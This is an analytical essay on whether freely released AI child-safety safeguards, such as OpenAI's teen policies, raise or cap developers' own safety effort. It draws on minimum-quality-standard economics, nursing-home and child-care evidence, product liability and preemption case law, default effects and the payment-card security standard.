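*The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003) shows that the result can reverse if we assume customers also care about things like design and brand. When the weaker company improves, it takes customers from the better one. An extra point of quality then costs the better company as much as before but brings in less money, so it lowers its quality.

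Take two homework assistants, A and B, and suppose that B pays three times as much as A for the same level of quality. With one choice of values for the rest of Garella's model, and quality measured on a scale of 100, each company's best choice depends on the other's:

A = (100 − B) / 2

B = (100 − A) / 8

Both equations hold when A is 46.7 and B is 6.7. If the law requires at least 20, B rises to 20 and A falls to 40. Some customers move from A to B, and the average customer gets slightly lower quality, even though the worst product is three times as good.

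Unlike a legal minimum, a released safeguard is free, and A can use it too. The same model can represent this in two ways. Suppose the safeguard provides a quality of 20. In the first version, a company that wants more has to build everything itself. A then earns about 4% more by taking the free safeguard than by paying for a quality of 40, so both companies end up at 20. In the second version, companies can build on the free safeguard and pay only for what they add, and both end up exactly 20 points above where they started.

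| Situation | Quality of A | Quality of B | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum and no free safeguard | 46.7 | 6.7 | 34.7 |
| Legal minimum of 20 | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| Free safeguard worth 20 that replaces a company's own work | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Free safeguard worth 20 that a company can build on | 66.7 | 26.7 | 54.7 |

The third row is the outcome that critics fear. In this example, it happens only if the free safeguard is worth more than about 18, because below that A earns more by building its own. If the safeguard is worth more than 46.7, even A's customers gain. The harmful range lies between these values, where the free safeguard is good enough for A, the best developer, to adopt but worse than what A would have built.

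The numbers are invented, but they give upstream developers some reason to make safeguards easy to extend. OpenAI's policies are easy to extend, since anyone can add a seventh policy and keep the other six. A classifier with fixed categories is harder to extend, although a developer can run a second filter alongside it.

Whether a minimum standard helps depends on the economic model. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) found that even a mild minimum makes society worse off when companies compete over how much they sell instead of over price. Economic theory therefore gives reasons why developers might stop at the minimum and reasons why they might not, but it can't predict which will happen with AI safeguards.

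### Whether buyers can see a safeguard

In Ronnen's model, the better company improves because customers notice the difference and pay for it. Garella and Petrakis (2004), in *Minimum Quality Standards and consumers’ information*, studied a market in which only some buyers can judge quality and the rest assume the worst. A minimum standard raises the lowest quality that these uninformed buyers can reasonably assume. This makes them willing to pay more, which gives companies a reason to improve even if they are all already above the minimum.

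But quality in the model also depends heavily on informed buyers. In the simplest case, where the two products don't compete and uninformed buyers assume a quality of zero, cutting the share of buyers who can judge quality from all to a fifth lowers quality by about 85%. A minimum standard set just below that reduced level raises quality by only about 4%. If no buyer can judge quality, companies don't invest in it at all.

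Parents choosing a homework assistant are close to that extreme. They can compare prices and see whether the answers make sense, but they can't see how often the filter misses a dangerous message. Since users do notice false alarms, competition may push companies towards lenient filters.

Experts also have trouble judging safeguards. When OpenAI announced a special version of ChatGPT for teenagers, Torney and Radesky welcomed the company's commitments in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but asked for evidence that they work. The child-safety experts quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* all wanted extensive independent testing before they would recommend the product. But in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025), Torney told US senators that platforms' terms of service create significant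 legal uncertainty for independent researchers.

Common Sense Media is trying to make the differences visible. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* describes the group's plan for an institute that would test chatbots as rigorously as cars are crash-tested. Common Sense Media isn't a neutral observer of OpenAI. It advised on the teen policies, and in January 2026 it announced that it and OpenAI were jointly backing a Californian ballot measure on children and AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). It has still criticised OpenAI's products.

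How such an institute publishes its results would matter. Buehler and Schuett point out in *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed* that a certificate for products above a certain quality leaves companies free to choose their level, whereas a legal minimum makes products more alike and may keep new companies out. But if the certificate has a single pass mark, companies could still do only enough to pass. Several grades, like the crash-safety star ratings for cars, would give a company that already passes a reason to improve.

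### Child care and nursing homes

Parents can't watch child care all day, so its quality, like that of AI safeguards, is hard for buyers to judge. Chipty and Witte (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations*, found that minimum standards can raise both the average and the highest quality in a local market, as Ronnen predicted. But both fell when the standards were so strict that good providers closed.

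The effect also depended on the kind of standard. *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry*, by Hotz and Xiao (2005), used voluntary accreditation as a sign that a provider exceeded the legal minimum. Where states required more staff per child, fewer centres opened, and existing ones were more likely to seek accreditation. Centres were less likely to seek it and made less profit where states required better-educated staff, possibly because they had to spend money on qualifications and had less left for other improvements.

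Nursing homes provide more direct evidence of a ceiling. Chen and Grabowski (2015) studied California and Ohio after both states raised their minimum staffing levels, using other states for comparison. The homes with the fewest staff hired more registered nurses and care assistants, while those with the most staff moved towards the minimum by reducing their number of care assistants.

Some providers stay below even a legal minimum. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) found that California's 2018 staffing rules increased care assistants' hours by 6.5%, but only about 70% of nursing homes met the new requirement for assistants.

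The child-care rules were compulsory and expensive, so some providers closed and others had to cut costs elsewhere. A free filter is unlikely to put a developer out of business. The main danger is that good developers may use it and stop building their own, whereas child-care providers had no free substitute.

### Industry custom in court

In a 1932 case about tugboats, a US federal appeals court rejected the idea that common practice is always good enough. The *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Tugs with working receivers heard the storm warnings and took shelter. The tugs' owners argued that most tug companies didn't supply receivers. The court held them liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard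 will not excuse their omission".

A companion app's maker therefore can't defend itself just by showing that every competitor uses the same six policies. If a cheap test would have revealed that its filter misses German threats, a court can find it careless for not running that test. Custom still counts as evidence, though, and a jury may well find it persuasive. Courts have traditionally judged doctors mainly by their profession's customary practice. If courts came to treat AI safety as a profession with its own accepted standards, using a common safeguard would offer more legal protection.

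Compliance with a regulation usually isn't a complete defence either. Under the American Restatement on product liability, it counts in a manufacturer's favour but doesn't prove that the product was safe. Texas law goes further and presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standard, although the injured person can argue that the standard was inadequate. Europe's new Product Liability Directive treats compliance as a defence only if complying with the law made the product defective.

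Legislators can strengthen the legal defence a company gets from following a checklist. Since 2018, Ohio has protected businesses against some lawsuits over stolen data if they follow a recognised security framework. A similar law for AI would encourage companies with no safeguards to adopt some. Companies that already had safeguards would know how much the law required for protection, and few would have a legal reason to do more unless the list of approved safeguards kept changing.

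### When federal rules stop states from going further

A federal safety rule can set a floor that states may exceed, or it can bar states from requiring more. Two Supreme Court cases about cars show how courts decide which effect a rule has.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose among several kinds of automatic protection and introduce them gradually. The court ruled 5–4 against the driver, finding that regulators had deliberately sought a mix of devices and that a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated this plan.

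*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a passenger who died wearing a lap-only seat belt. Federal rules let manufacturers install either this or a lap-and-shoulder belt. The court unanimously allowed the lawsuit because regulators had offered the choice mainly to save money, and no wider regulatory purpose depended on it.

Suppose a future federal rule lets chatbot makers choose among five approved filters. If regulators want variety so that one flaw can't affect every product, a state law requiring one particular filter could be preempted, as the state claim in *Geier* was. If regulators offer the choice only to keep costs down, *Williamson* suggests that states could require more.

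Transformer reported in December 2026 that the three major frontier AI bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would all leave stronger state laws in place, which makes them floors by design. But the law behind the rules in *Geier* also stated that compliance didn't exempt anyone from liability under state common law, and the majority still blocked the claim. To keep the federal standards as floors, Congress would have to make that intention very clear, and the regulator would have to avoid rules that depend on states requiring nothing more.

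### What people do with defaults

The best evidence that a default can hold people back comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its savings plan at 3% of their pay. Under the new system, 86% took part, compared with about half of those hired the year before. Many kept both the 3% rate and the default investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. The default therefore increased savings for people who would have saved nothing, but probably reduced them for some who would have chosen a higher rate.

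Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large average effect, with wide variation. Defaults were more effective when people took them as a recommendation. Many small developers probably see a policy from OpenAI that way, even though OpenAI calls it a starting point.

Software developers also tend to do only the security work they are asked to do. In an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues (2017), 20 computer science students programmed a registration system. Ten of them received no instructions about security, and none of those ten stored the passwords safely. A good default would have improved their work, because it would not have replaced anything safer. But the students had no customers to lose, and a company that makes products for children may be more careful.

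### The payment-card checklist

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require businesses that handle card numbers to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a shared minimum enforced mainly through contracts. The standard therefore shows what can happen when a checklist stands in for security.

Many businesses don't keep meeting this minimum. Verizon, which sells compliance assessments, reported in 2020 that 27.9% of the organisations it assessed had maintained full compliance in 2019, compared with 55.4% in 2016. A business can pass its annual assessment and then let its protections lapse.

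Certificates can also be unreliable. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 known weaknesses and tested it with six commercial compliance scanners. None fully followed the official scanning rules, and some certified the shop while it still had serious faults. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. A customer who relies on such a certificate can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so the careful company gains little by doing more.

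The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and by the end of the year criminals had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Heartland, a payment processor, was also certified when attackers broke in. After the breach became public in 2009, the company developed stronger encryption than the standard required. Heartland's response suggests that an expensive failure can push a company to exceed the minimum when certification has not.

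Defenders of the standard point out that investigators usually find a breached company was out of compliance at the time of the attack. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because investigators look hardest for violations after a breach, and the scans suggest that many unbreached companies would fail the same inspection. None of these findings shows how much businesses would have spent on security without the standard, so they can't establish whether it led any of them to aim lower.

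### Use of the teen policies since March 2026

ROOST hoped developers would do more than copy the released policies. At the April office hours, the ROOST Model Community invited people to contribute policies they had adapted, shortened, expanded or translated. Two days after the release, ludovic-openai's discussion thread had no replies, but it was too early for that to mean much. In May, ROOST's public repository had sections for gpt-oss-safeguard, demonstration projects and general resources, but no separate section for adapted teen policies.

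The clearest documented extension of the original policies is still everyone.ai's policy on exclusivity and overreliance. But everyone.ai advised on the original policies, so its example is weak evidence of what an ordinary downstream developer does.

Other groups are working on the gaps. Vys' *Part 1* presents an open policy on teenage self-harm and suicidal thoughts, for which OpenAI's pack has no separate policy. Vys, which works on child safety, developed it with Zentropi, a maker of content classifiers, and people labelled more than 1,100 posts to test it. Besides allowing or blocking a post, the policy has an option to leave it up but keep it out of recommendations. The version for ages 13 to 15 removes posts about active suicidal thoughts, while the version for ages 13 to 17 leaves them up behind a warning. Vys doesn't describe its policy as an extension of OpenAI's, so the example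 shows that work above the floor continues, but not that the floor encouraged it.

ROOST doesn't treat the existing tools as sufficient either. In *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026), it announced a partnership with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, to develop open safeguards for young people who use chatbots. OpenAI's pack, which includes a policy on romantic roleplay, was already available, but ROOST still described "little to no open, purpose-built tooling" for the harms specific to chatbots.

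There is no public count of unchanged copies. Someone could search public code for distinctive sentences from the six policies and sort the results into exact copies, translations, shortened versions and extensions. This would miss most companies' private code and overrepresent hobby projects. An unchanged copy also doesn't prove that its developer added nothing else, because the product may have other protections.

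### What small developers report

Most research on small AI developers predates today's guard models. Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed 225 AI startups for *Ethical AI Development* and found that 58% had adopted ethical principles. Startups that shared data with large technology companies were more likely to take expensive steps to follow their principles, such as discarding training data or turning down business. This suggests that ties to a large company can accompany greater effort, though these startups may also have had more money or more demanding customers.

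Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people who worked with machine learning outside the large technology companies. The interviewees said that limited money and the lack of in-house research teams constrained their work. These constraints support the case for sharing safeguards, but the interviews don't show what developers do with the time and money they save.

Nobody appears to have measured whether a released AI safeguard makes developers do more or less of their own safety work. Researchers could test this by recruiting 200 small teams, paying each to build a chatbot for teenagers, and giving OpenAI's policies to a randomly chosen half. They would record how long each team spent on safety and test every chatbot on harms inside and outside the six areas. If the policies act as a floor, the teams that received them would build fewer very unsafe chatbots. Those teams would build fewer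 excellent ones if the policies act as a ceiling, especially on harms that the policies leave out. The teams would need a realistic reason to do well, such as a prize for the safest product, and the experiment could vary whether they knew that the tests would go beyond the six areas.
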